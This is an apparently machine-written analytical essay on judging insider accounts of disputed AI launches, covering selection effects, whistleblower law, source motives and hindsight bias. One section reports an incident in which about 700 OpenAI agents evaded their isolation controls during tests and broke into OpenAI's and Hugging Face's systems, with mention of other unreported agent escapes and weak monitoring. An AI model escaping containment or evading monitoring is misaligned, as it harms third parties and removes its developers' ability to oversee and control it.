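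The finding about product safety conflicts less than it seems to with what the directors have said since. Their complaints included Microsoft's unreviewed test in India, but their objection was that Altman had not told them about it. If he gave Murati a false account of the lawyers' view on GPT-4 Turbo, that was also a matter of honesty. A lawyer could reasonably classify both as a loss of trust, even though each concerned a safety review. The summary is good evidence that the directors did not dismiss Altman because they thought a particular model was dangerous, but it is not evidence about whether he told Murati the truth.

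OpenAI published only a summary of the WilmerHale report, as OODAloop (2024) noted at the time. The company's announcement mentions several briefings to the committee, but outsiders can't tell how detailed any written version was or whether the lawyers asked Kwon about his conversation with Altman. The committee that hired WilmerHale received its findings and then recommended that the board endorse Altman's return. WilmerHale may have been fair, but readers have to take that on trust, as they would with an anonymous source.

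Sutskever's later deposition supports the finding that the directors acted hastily in dismissing Altman, even though Sutskever had no wish to help him.

### Outside investigators inside OpenAI

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, several OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no launch was involved. The incident is relevant here because OpenAI afterwards let outsiders examine some of its internal records.

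OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. It brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to assess how the models had behaved.

Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's. METR took no payment for the work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators said that nothing it removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

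That statement makes their findings about the models much more credible. The findings also corrected earlier accounts, which had suggested that one or two of the company's AI agents took part in the attack. About 700 did, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI had a large influence on what the investigators studied. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gave the figures for July 7 to 13, "the period OpenAI defined as in-scope for this incident". The full report's stated dates go back to June 26, but even this longer period excludes the spring. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI's own report traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the attack.

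The most damaging admission came from OpenAI, which said that the failure was one of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as much as security. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) goes further, implying that OpenAI noticed the signs at the time. But a behaviour can appear in a company's logs in May and go unnoticed until investigators search the logs in August. To show that OpenAI ignored a sign, a critic would need to name somebody who saw it at the time and understood it.

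The two employees whose emails the *New York Times* later described had apparently noticed a related problem, poor monitoring of models during tests, months before the attack. Neither investigation was meant to establish what staff had told management. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an effort to reconstruct the agents' activity, understand why safeguards failed and prevent a repetition. The METR and Redwood investigators were there to study the models, and six days would have been very little time to trace warnings through the company's correspondence as well, even if OpenAI had offered it.

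### How often the records agreed with insiders

The table takes six claims that insiders or hired testers made and compares them with what the companies published about the same events.

| Claim | What the company published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Testers doubted the April 2025 update and OpenAI released it anyway | A full admission, about a week after the release | Borne out, with a dispute over how specific the doubts were |
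| Apollo advised against deploying an early Claude Opus 4 | The advice itself, at launch | Borne out; Anthropic then changed the model |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the safety board's review | No mention in 2023; a denial and then an admission in 2024 | Borne out, after the denial |
| OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's final tests into a week | A system card without a timetable | Left untouched by the card, though a company representative conceded the haste |
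| Altman misled Murati about the review of GPT-4 Turbo | A finding of lost trust, without particulars | Left untouched |
| Employees warned executives about monitoring before July 2026 | Reports on the models and the safeguards | Left untouched |

Company publications confirmed three of the six claims and did not address the other three. None of the publications showed an insider's main claim to be false. The GPT-4o system card came closest to a refutation, but the allegation it undercuts, that OpenAI did only one week of testing, came from lawyers rather than insiders.

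A company with a document that disproved an embarrassing claim would have a strong reason to publish it, so the lack of any refutation is mild evidence in the insiders' favour. The evidence is only mild because companies also keep documents private to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping people who are suing them. Six cases are also too few to support a percentage, and all six became public because someone had a complaint.

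The three claims that companies confirmed are about what a model did, what testers thought of it, or whether a board had reviewed it. Companies neither confirmed nor contradicted three others, which depend on a test schedule, a conversation and some emails. They very rarely publish any of those.

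## Who speaks, who stays silent, and how does that skew the record?

All six claims in the last comparison became public because someone had a complaint and was willing to voice it. Many other launches led to no public complaint, either because nobody objected or because the people who did kept quiet. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some events or people are more likely than others to enter the record. It can hide overridden warnings or make them look more common than they are.

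### What it cost to speak

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason to stay silent. Much of their pay was company equity that could be worth millions of dollars. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose equity they had already earned.

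Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel the equity, including papers Altman had signed in April 2023. He may have signed them without reading the clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

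A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. OpenAI also had a subtler way to pressure former staff, because the documents let it exclude people from the sales it organised, which were usually their only chance to sell equity in a private company. In June 2024 it said that former employees could sell on the same terms as current ones.

The sums are large enough to matter to almost anyone. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified for the company in May 2026 that his stake was worth more than $50 million, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. He had already sold more than $10 million of shares, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge's live blog of the trial. Achiam joined in 2017, so most of his colleagues probably hold much less.

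Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in April 2024, and thought he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would do that over a mild worry, so while the agreements were in force, the public was most likely to hear from the most alarmed former employees. Someone who thought a launch merely careless had good reason to sign and stay quiet. The *Right to Warn* letter came out less than two weeks after OpenAI lifted the restrictions. Some signers may have been waiting for that, though the letter must have taken time to organise.

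Employees who speak up while still at a company can lose their jobs. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024. He said this was partly because he had sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that the memo was a reason. Either way, his colleagues saw him lose his job after writing to the board.

Outside critics can face consequences too. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, received a subpoena from OpenAI at his home while the company was gathering facts for its defence against Musk, according to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. OpenAI may have had a legitimate legal reason for the subpoena, but it may still make other small organisations hesitate to speak.

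### What the law now protects

The *Right to Warn* letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while few of the risks it raised were regulated. Legislators have since dealt with part of that problem. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with power over them or power to investigate | In force since January 1, 2026 |
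| EU AI Act, through the 2019 whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors and some others | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2, 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal officials, Congress, or people inside the company | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |

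SB 53 bars a company from using a contract to stop a covered employee from making such a report, which OpenAI's critics accused its old agreements of doing. But the law covers only a few people and a few kinds of danger. A member of ChatGPT's Model Behavior team who thought the April 2025 update was too flattering would probably have had no protection, because neither the job nor the concern fits the law's definitions.

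A tester in the position of those who worked on GPT-4o might do better under SB 53. The act requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so if a company skipped a test that its framework promised, the tester could report a breach of the act, even though rushing is not in itself a catastrophic danger.

The largest developers must also let employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on any investigation, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. This should make it easier to tell whether a warning reached someone who could stop a launch. The warning may still arrive too late, since a report made a week before a release could reach the directors two months after the release.

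The European directive is the only one of these laws that can protect whistleblowers who go to the press. They must normally have reported the breach to the authorities first and seen no proper action within a few months, or have good reason to believe that the danger is imminent or that the authorities would not help. An engineer in San Francisco can use the anonymous reporting tool that the EU's AI Office opened in November 2025, but would have a hard time enforcing European employment rights against a Californian employer.

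The federal bill is broader than SB 53 because it would protect workers who report that their company failed to respond to a serious danger, even if the company broke no law. It would also let them claim their jobs back and twice their lost pay. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

SB 53 and the federal bill both direct warnings to officials and managers, so more employees may speak up without the public hearing any more about particular launches. California's attorney general is due to start publishing yearly summaries of employees' reports in 2027. The summaries will be anonymous and won't identify launches, but they should give outsiders a count that doesn't depend on which warnings journalists or lawyers select.

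### The warnings that worked

An employee who loses an argument about a launch may resign in anger and tell a reporter why. If she wins, she goes back to work, and the only visible result is a product that ships a month late or without a feature.

Former employees are an unusual sample of the people who worked on a launch. On October 5, 2026, former AI researchers, including Jacob Coxon, who had recently quit Anthropic, warned the New York City Council that humans could lose control of AI. According to Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big that risk was. The researchers had all left their companies, and the companies chose their own representatives. A worried employee who stayed because she had won most of her arguments was unlikely to appear for either side.

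Evidence about warnings that companies heeded is scarce, even where a company has a formal body to issue them. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee, which Altman had just left, the authority to delay launches until it was satisfied about safety. In late 2025, O'Brien asked the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential.

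Kolter answered six months later, on May 12, 2026, as a defence witness in Musk's lawsuit. He testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Lopatto and Field. The number is probably right. Kolter is on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and the company had called him, but he was under oath, and the committee's records could have contradicted him.

Kolter's quoted answer is about requests, although the live blog introduces it by reporting that the committee had delayed releases. The blog does not give the models, the reasons or what OpenAI did next. The word "formally" also excludes any concern that management settled before the committee made a formal request. Whether two requests is many or few depends on how many releases the committee examined.

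KTVU's log of the same testimony leaves out the two requests. It includes Kolter's estimate that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI and his statement that "it has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety". He joined the board in August 2024, so that experience does not cover the launches of ChatGPT, GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

In a letter of September 9, Senator Blumenthal asked Altman whether OpenAI had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations, and if so which (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). A full answer would be more useful than Kolter's figure, which counts the committee's formal requests for a delay, because it would show how often the committee asked for something and did not get it.

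The letter also gives a reason to suspect that outsiders miss many incidents. It quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who told Time after the Hugging Face attack that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The remark is vague and concerns escapes by AI agents rather than launches. But the attack became public because it had a victim outside OpenAI, and a similar escape that stayed on the company's own computers could easily have gone unreported.

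Delays that a company admits to are also a skewed sample. A company has to explain why a promised launch is late, but it can postpone an unannounced one without telling anybody. In July 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI was postponing a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, for further testing. He confirmed that the launch had been due the following week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, said the company could not withdraw such a model once it was out. This delay may be one of Kolter's two, or the committee may have had nothing to do with it.

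Companies sometimes admit to changing a product without disclosing what they changed. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told CNBC in July 2026 that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with US officials before it released GPT-5.6 widely, but he did not detail them. OpenAI may have made some of those changes in response to a serious warning. The public learned a little more about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back that autumn. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns raised by the company's own researchers.

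### Forty invented launches

A hypothetical example can illustrate how much these gaps should affect what a reader believes. Suppose a company made 40 launches. In 10, an executive overrode a serious warning, and in the other 30 there was only ordinary dissent, such as a tester who wanted another week or a colleague who disliked the product.

Suppose also that a story about ignored warnings reaches the press after 60% of the launches with an overridden warning and 15% of the launches with ordinary dissent. On average, that makes 6 stories from the first group and 4.5 from the second. A reader who sees one of these stories, and knows nothing else, should raise the probability that it describes an overridden warning from 25% to 57% (6 out of 10.5). The likelihood ratio is 4 (60% divided by 15%).

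Now suppose the reader sees a document that did not come from the story's source, such as the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. If minutes like these are five times as likely when the executive overrode a warning as when she did not, the reader's belief that she did should rise from 57% to 87%.

If instead he finds the same story in two newspapers, a book, a lawsuit and a senator's letter, and all five got it from one former employee, his belief should stay at 57%. If he mistakes them for five independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, he will multiply the odds by 1,024 and end up 99.7% sure. Readers could easily make this mistake with the GPT-4 Turbo story, because its many retellings may rest on one firsthand witness.

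Nobody knows the real leak rates, so the table shows how much the answer changes at different rates. It keeps the 10 overridden warnings and 30 ordinary launches.

| Overridden warnings that leak | Ordinary dissent that leaks as a story of ignored warnings | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a story | Belief if no story appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 4 | 57% | 14% |
| 90% | 15% | 6 | 67% | 4% |
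| 30% | 15% | 2 | 40% | 22% |
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 80% | 12% |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 40% | 16% |
| 30% | 7.5% | 4 | 57% | 20% |

The leak rate for ordinary dissent matters most to a reader judging a published story. Even if every overridden warning leaked, a story would raise the reader's belief only to 69%. If just 1% of ordinary disputes became such stories, a story would raise that belief to 95%. The result therefore depends heavily on how serious a disagreement must be before reporters and editors call it an ignored warning.

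The last row is a simple model of exit agreements, which might halve both leak rates. A leaked story is then exactly as persuasive as before, but the lack of a story is less reassuring because more overridden warnings stay hidden. In practice, the agreements may not have reduced leaks equally for both kinds of launch.

Secrecy inside a company could also make overridden warnings less likely to leak than the example assumes. Suppose each person who knows of a dispute has a 1% chance of telling a reporter, independently of the others. If all 200 safety staff know, the chance that at least one talks is 87%. If only the 20 people closest to the decision know, it is 18%. Complaints about a deadline can spread through a whole department, while only the few people in the meeting may know that an executive refused to delay a launch.

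The conclusion a reader should draw from a story also depends on how often he already thought AI companies override warnings. With the original leak rates but only 4 overridden warnings in 40 launches, a story should leave him 31% confident that a warning was overridden, so he would still think the dissent was more likely ordinary. Two careful readers can therefore agree about everything in a newspaper story and still disagree about whether a warning was overridden.

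### OpenAI's share of the record

The same arithmetic could help explain why most of the evidence is about OpenAI. If a rival also made 40 launches and overrode 10 serious warnings, but its staff were a quarter as likely to talk, the public would see 10 or 11 stories about the first company and 2 or 3 about the rival, even though the two had behaved identically.

OpenAI's conduct may still be part of the explanation. Its former directors and former chief technology officer accused its chief executive of misleading them, and no group as senior has publicly done the same at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. But OpenAI's directors had also dismissed him and failed to keep him out, which gave them and their allies a reason to explain themselves in public.

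Company size explains less. Google and Meta are older companies with far more staff, and they offer AI products to billions of people, yet their employees have given far fewer public accounts of disputed launches. Fame probably matters more than headcount. Reporters who have covered one company for years have sources there to call when the next launch goes wrong, and each story may encourage another employee to come forward.

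TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI has also given its critics much material by publishing its model evaluations and safety framework. When OpenAI dropped a testing requirement in April 2025, a former employee could show which words had changed. A company that publishes vaguer commitments is harder to catch breaking one. Publishing cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic publishes long reports too.

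Lawsuits are the clearest cause of the difference in sworn evidence, and even at the Musk trial the court heard much less about xAI than about OpenAI. Musk presented himself on the stand as a leading advocate of AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He also tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

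Losing that fight did not expose xAI's launches to the same kind of questioning as OpenAI's. Lopatto (2026), who was in the courtroom, wrote that the lawyers would not discuss the safety details of any specific product and that only a limited line of questioning could go ahead. She had hoped to hear about the July 2025 episode in which xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler".

None of these explanations weakens the evidence about a particular launch. OpenAI's admission about the April 2025 update would be equally strong evidence about that update if every other company had done worse. Comparing the companies fairly would require similar records from each, such as a list of the launches a safety body asked to delay and what management did about each request. At the trial, Rosie Campbell called her own comparison of OpenAI with xAI a "speculative opinion".

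## How much should a source's motive count?

Most people whose accounts of OpenAI's launches became public had something to gain or lose by giving them, and each side has used this against the other. Gold and Delouya report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that when the jury rejected Musk's suit, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk's lawyers had earlier pressed Sutskever to say how much his stake in OpenAI was worth. It was fair for the lawyers to raise both points, but a speaker's interest does not settle whether a particular statement about a launch is true.

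### What each of them stood to gain

Musk founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year. He asked the court to remove Altman and Greg Brockman from their jobs, undo OpenAI's restructuring and make the company pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm. None of that money would have gone to Musk, but a ruling in his favour would have badly hurt a competitor that was planning to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg Government reported that he also made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI in 2025.

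Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, so his interest mainly affected which witnesses and documents his lawyers presented. It matters more in judging the testimony of Shivon Zilis, who said under oath that the board had voiced extreme concern about the release of ChatGPT. Zilis is an executive at Musk's companies and the mother of four of his children, and Gold and Delouya report that she passed him news of OpenAI after he left. Readers are right to want someone else to confirm her account, and Toner partly did so when she testified that the board had learned of the launch from social media.

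Altman says he has no direct equity in OpenAI, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator. Musk was also asking the judge to remove Altman from his job.

Sutskever founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that its value had increased since he left, though his lawyer told him not to give the amount. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, "because I don't know who else it would be". Companies often pay the legal costs of former executives who testify about their old jobs, so this need not mean that OpenAI was buying his goodwill. But it gave him a reason to go easy on the company, and he did not withdraw his accusations.

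Sutskever's interest was different in 2023, when he wrote the memo to the directors. He already wanted them to dismiss Altman, and in one section he accused Altman of "undermining Ilya", so part of the memo was about his own grievance.

Murati supplied much of the material for that memo. The document that dismissed Altman also made her interim chief executive, so her complaints led to her getting his job, at least for a weekend. She does not seem to have wanted it on those terms. Field reported that Toner testified Murati would serve only if the directors could "legitimize" their decision. One night that weekend, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could return, and she told him she hoped Microsoft's chief executive could help "undo this".

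In Field's account, Toner also testified that Murati had waited to see "which way the wind would blow" when her own choice could have decided the matter. Toner had a reason to blame Murati, who helped defeat the directors by changing sides.

Murati later founded Thinking Machines Lab, another competitor of OpenAI, so by the time jurors heard her deposition she could gain from anything that damaged Altman. But she described her concerns as "completely management related", which is milder than Musk's lawyers would have liked. She stood by her criticisms when she helped the directors remove Altman, when she then helped him return, and when she testified as the head of a rival company, and that consistency is hard to explain by any one of her interests.

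OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy looked for a motive in Toner's connections. She asked Sutskever whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, and he said he had vague knowledge of it. She established that Holden Karnofsky, whom Sutskever linked to the foundation, is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, the sister of Dario Amodei. Eddy also raised Toner's October 2023 article. Sutskever recalled that it praised Anthropic, and he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to have written it. At one point he had supported removing her from the board.

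Sutskever testified that on the weekend after Altman's dismissal, the directors discussed a plan for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He remembered Toner as the most supportive director, but did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever had been very unhappy about the idea, so he was not a neutral witness.

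If he remembered correctly, Toner trusted Anthropic's leaders more than OpenAI's. That preference could have made her judge OpenAI's launches too harshly, or she could have formed it because of what she saw as a director. A reader who knows only whom she favoured can't tell which happened. Her preference doesn't affect her claim that Microsoft gave Indian users GPT-4 without the safety board's approval, because Microsoft has admitted it.

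The people who relay these accounts have motives too. A company spokesperson's job is to protect the company. Authors want to sell books, and a story of ignored warnings sells better than one of an orderly review. Lawyers who sue for bereaved families in the United States usually work for a contingency fee, a share of what the family wins. That gives them a reason to put the most dramatic version of events in a complaint, but also to turn down cases they expect to lose.

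### What a motive can distort

Near the end of Sutskever's deposition, Eddy complained that Musk's lawyers had given Sutskever exhibits with passages already highlighted, while OpenAI's lawyers received clean copies. Steven Molo, for Musk, agreed that the highlighting was not in the original documents. Nobody suggested that Musk's lawyers had altered the words, but the highlighting could still draw Sutskever's attention to a few sentences and away from the surrounding text.

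A motive usually leads a source to omit evidence rather than forge it. Forging an email is a crime, and the person who supposedly sent or received it can expose the forgery, while leaving out the next email in the thread is legal and easy. Sutskever testified that the independent directors asked him for "supporting screenshots" after he had told them what he thought of Altman. Readers can therefore trust that the messages existed while doubting that they were typical. OpenAI's first account of the flattering update of April 2025 was also selective, since it left out the testers' doubts, which the company disclosed days later.

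A source's choice of what to disclose matters less when the other side has the same records and a reason to use them. If Murati left out a message in which Kwon told her that Altman had described Kwon's advice correctly, Altman or Kwon could produce it. When a company publishes a summary of its own tests, outsiders lack this protection because nobody else has the full results.

The date of a statement can rule out some motives. In September 2022, about two years before she left OpenAI, Murati wrote to Altman that the company's main goal had become earning $100 million in revenue and that, in his view, "it didn't matter how we got to this number". She had not yet founded her own company, so she cannot have written this to help it. She may have had other motives, such as wanting more control over her department.

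A motive can make a source more likely to report something true, as well as something false. People who dismiss a source as "disgruntled" tend to overlook this. Suppose a contented employee who saw an executive override a warning would tell a reporter 10% of the time, and would falsely claim to have seen an override 2% of the time when none happened. For a resentful employee, the figures might be 60% and 20%. The contented employee's accusation is then five times as likely if the override happened than if it didn't, and the resentful employee's is three times as likely. A reader who started at even odds should be 83% confident after hearing the contented employee and 75% confident after hearing the resentful one. The resentful employee is ten times as likely to make a false accusation, but their accusation is only somewhat weaker evidence.

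### Statements that cost the speaker something

American courts usually exclude secondhand statements, but they make an exception for some statements against interest. If a person who cannot testify once said something so damaging to himself that a reasonable person would have said it only if he believed it, a court may let a jury hear it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited this exception. Police had found cocaine in a man's car, and he admitted knowing about it but said it belonged to someone else. The justices held that the exception covers only remarks that incriminate the speaker, because a person can mix a confession with an attempt to shift the blame.

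Readers can divide Sutskever's deposition in a similar way. His criticism of Altman ran against his financial interest in OpenAI. His concession that he had relied on secondhand knowledge helped OpenAI, but it also made his own memo, which had helped to bring down Altman, look careless. Because both statements went against his own interests, they deserve more weight than Savitt's remark about sabotage.

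In the best-known sacrifice by a critic, Daniel Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI equity by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement. He told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that the equity, most of his family's wealth, was worth about $1.7 million. *OpenAI Exodus*, a blogger's summary of the resignations that spring, says he gave it up, but OpenAI soon dropped its threat to cancel it.

The risk he took is still strong evidence that he meant what he said, because he did not know in April 2024 that OpenAI would back down. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, since a sincere person can misunderstand a meeting or repeat a colleague's mistake. It took Microsoft's admission to prove him right about the test in India.

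It is less clear what a more recent critic, Jacob Coxon, gave up. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But he still owns equity in OpenAI, his employer before Anthropic. His warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade hardly promotes either company, but a complaint about Anthropic in particular could benefit OpenAI.

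### Do rewards bring false accusations?

Nobody pays AI employees a reward for reporting an ignored launch warning. But under US law, people who report some kinds of fraud can be paid, and researchers have used those payments to study whether money makes accusers less reliable. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

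Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that were not revealed by the company's own management or board. The share was 41% in healthcare, where rewards for whistleblowers are more often available because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for regulation and layers of management.

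They then tested whether the rewards also brought baseless claims. Among shareholder lawsuits against companies of this size, they classed 13 of 30 healthcare suits (43%) as frivolous, compared with 58% in other industries. (The paper prints 36.7% for healthcare, which does not match its own counts.) With only 30 healthcare suits, the gap could be chance. The test is also indirect, because it counts frivolous suits by shareholders rather than false reports by employees.

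Dyck and colleagues listed "vengeance" as a possible benefit for three of the whistleblowers. One was Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy. He tried to profit by betting against its shares, but stopped when he realised that this broke insider-trading rules. Hoping for payment or work, he then offered his information to an investor who bets on falling prices, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, but got only a small consulting contract. His accusation against Dynegy still passed the researchers' checks for merit. The study's main weakness for this question is that the researchers removed weak cases before they looked at motives, so they could not count vengeful employees whose accusations were false.

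Journalists also benefited a little. Of 17 who exposed a fraud, three had a better job a year later and none had a worse one. Among 154 colleagues in similar positions, 10% had moved up and 12% had moved down. This suggests that a scoop helps a journalist's career, although one that turns out to be wrong can end it.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, came closer to an experiment. They studied 5,138 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. In that period, three appeals court rulings raised the likely rewards in some parts of the country but not others, so the researchers could compare how suits changed in each. Where rewards rose, people filed 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department, which decides whether to join each suit, investigated them for 36.5% longer on average. The shares of suits that it joined and that ended in a settlement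 each rose by about 3%.

The share of suits that settled increased, which suggests that the larger rewards attracted claims at least as good as the existing ones. If money had mainly attracted worthless claims, the share should have fallen. For example, if 28 of every 100 suits settle, adding seven worthless suits would lower the share to about 26%.

Most of the existing whistleblower suits seem to have been weak. Dey and colleagues note that fewer than 30% settled, "suggesting that most lawsuits lack merit (or sufficiently strong evidence)". HSF Kramer's *Digging into FCA stats part I* (2021), which a law firm wrote for companies' in-house lawyers, reports that the government received nothing in nearly three-fourths of whistleblower suits, and in 90% of those that the Justice Department declined to join. The firm has an interest in telling companies that they can win, but its figures are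 consistent with the researchers' findings.

The claims in a suit that recovers nothing may still be true. Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, found that the Justice Department chooses cases partly according to its resources and the defendant's power, so a company rich enough to fight may escape a well-founded claim.

Tips to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, are a better example of the problem, because judging its whistleblowers by a random tip would give a very low opinion of them. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties over $1 million. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. In 2025 the agency barred five people from the programme for frivolous award claims and awarded more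 than $60 million to 48 others.

The difference probably lies in how much effort it takes to make a claim. A tip takes a few minutes, whereas a False Claims Act suit needs a willing lawyer and an account that can survive an official investigation, which usually begins before the defendant sees the suit. *Noise Reduction*, a law review article, uses a mathematical model to argue that rewards paid through courts can screen out poor information better than an agency's tip line can. Accusations about AI launches often go through no such screening. Anyone can write a post on X, and newspapers report a family's complaint against OpenAI without waiting for an official investigation.

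Musk is a competitor, so evidence about lawsuits by business rivals is relevant to his. *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (Tushnet, 2012) reports Engstrom's finding that rivals who bring False Claims Act suits win quite often but recover small sums. They may be suing as part of a wider fight with the other company. A rival's suit can therefore have an ulterior purpose and still be well founded. Musk's suit was of a different type and failed because he filed too late, so its result is not evidence for or against this.

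### One discount for both sides

The fairest way to adjust for motive is to ask how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. Grudges, shares, salaries and loyalties can all affect the answer, and the test applies equally to a company's spokesperson and a former employee.

Suppose a company would deny an accusation 95% of the time if it were false and 85% of the time if it were true. After a denial, a reader who began at even odds should be only 53% confident that the accusation is false. An accusation may justify an equally small adjustment if the accuser's fee or cause depends on it. The table applies this reasoning to statements from both sides.

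| Statement | Speaker's interest | Likely to say it if false? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's lawyer asked an expert to assume that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review | Winning the case | Yes, since he was only posing a premise | Almost none |
| OpenAI's spokesperson said it "didn't cut corners" on GPT-4o | Protecting the company | Yes | Almost none |
| OpenAI's representative said the time for GPT-4o's tests was "squeezed" | Protecting the company | Very unlikely | Heavy |
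| Murati said GPT-4 Turbo went through review | Looks diligent, but helps Altman's side | Unlikely, since Microsoft and OpenAI have the records | Fairly heavy |
| Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in India | Protecting the company | Yes, knowingly or by mistake | Light, as its reversal confirmed |

A reader should discount a speaker's own word for motive once, then look for evidence that does not depend on it. If Murati's account of Altman's remark is less credible because she now runs a competitor, a denial from OpenAI would be less credible for the same reason, since its executives have shares that could lose value if people believed her. A dated message from Kwon would be about equally strong evidence whether Murati or OpenAI supplied it, provided readers could see the rest of the conversation.

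## How does knowing the outcome change the way warnings look?

A source who has no grudge and owns no shares can still give a distorted account because she knows how the launch turned out. Hindsight bias can make an old warning look clearer to her than it was at the time. Outcome bias makes people judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew, so an executive looks more reckless if the launch went badly.

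### The experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first measured hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students in Israel a short description of a real but obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without learning what had happened. Four other groups read the same text plus a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. In one run, students who were told no outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, and students who were told that the British had won gave them 57%.

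In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by about 11 percentage points on average. Their belief also changed which facts they considered important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight than the others to a remark that British officers had learned caution only after defeats.

He then asked new students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the effect shrank only to about 9 points. In a third experiment, students guessed what people who did not know the outcome had answered, much as a reader guesses what an executive could have foreseen. Their guesses were also about 9 points too high.

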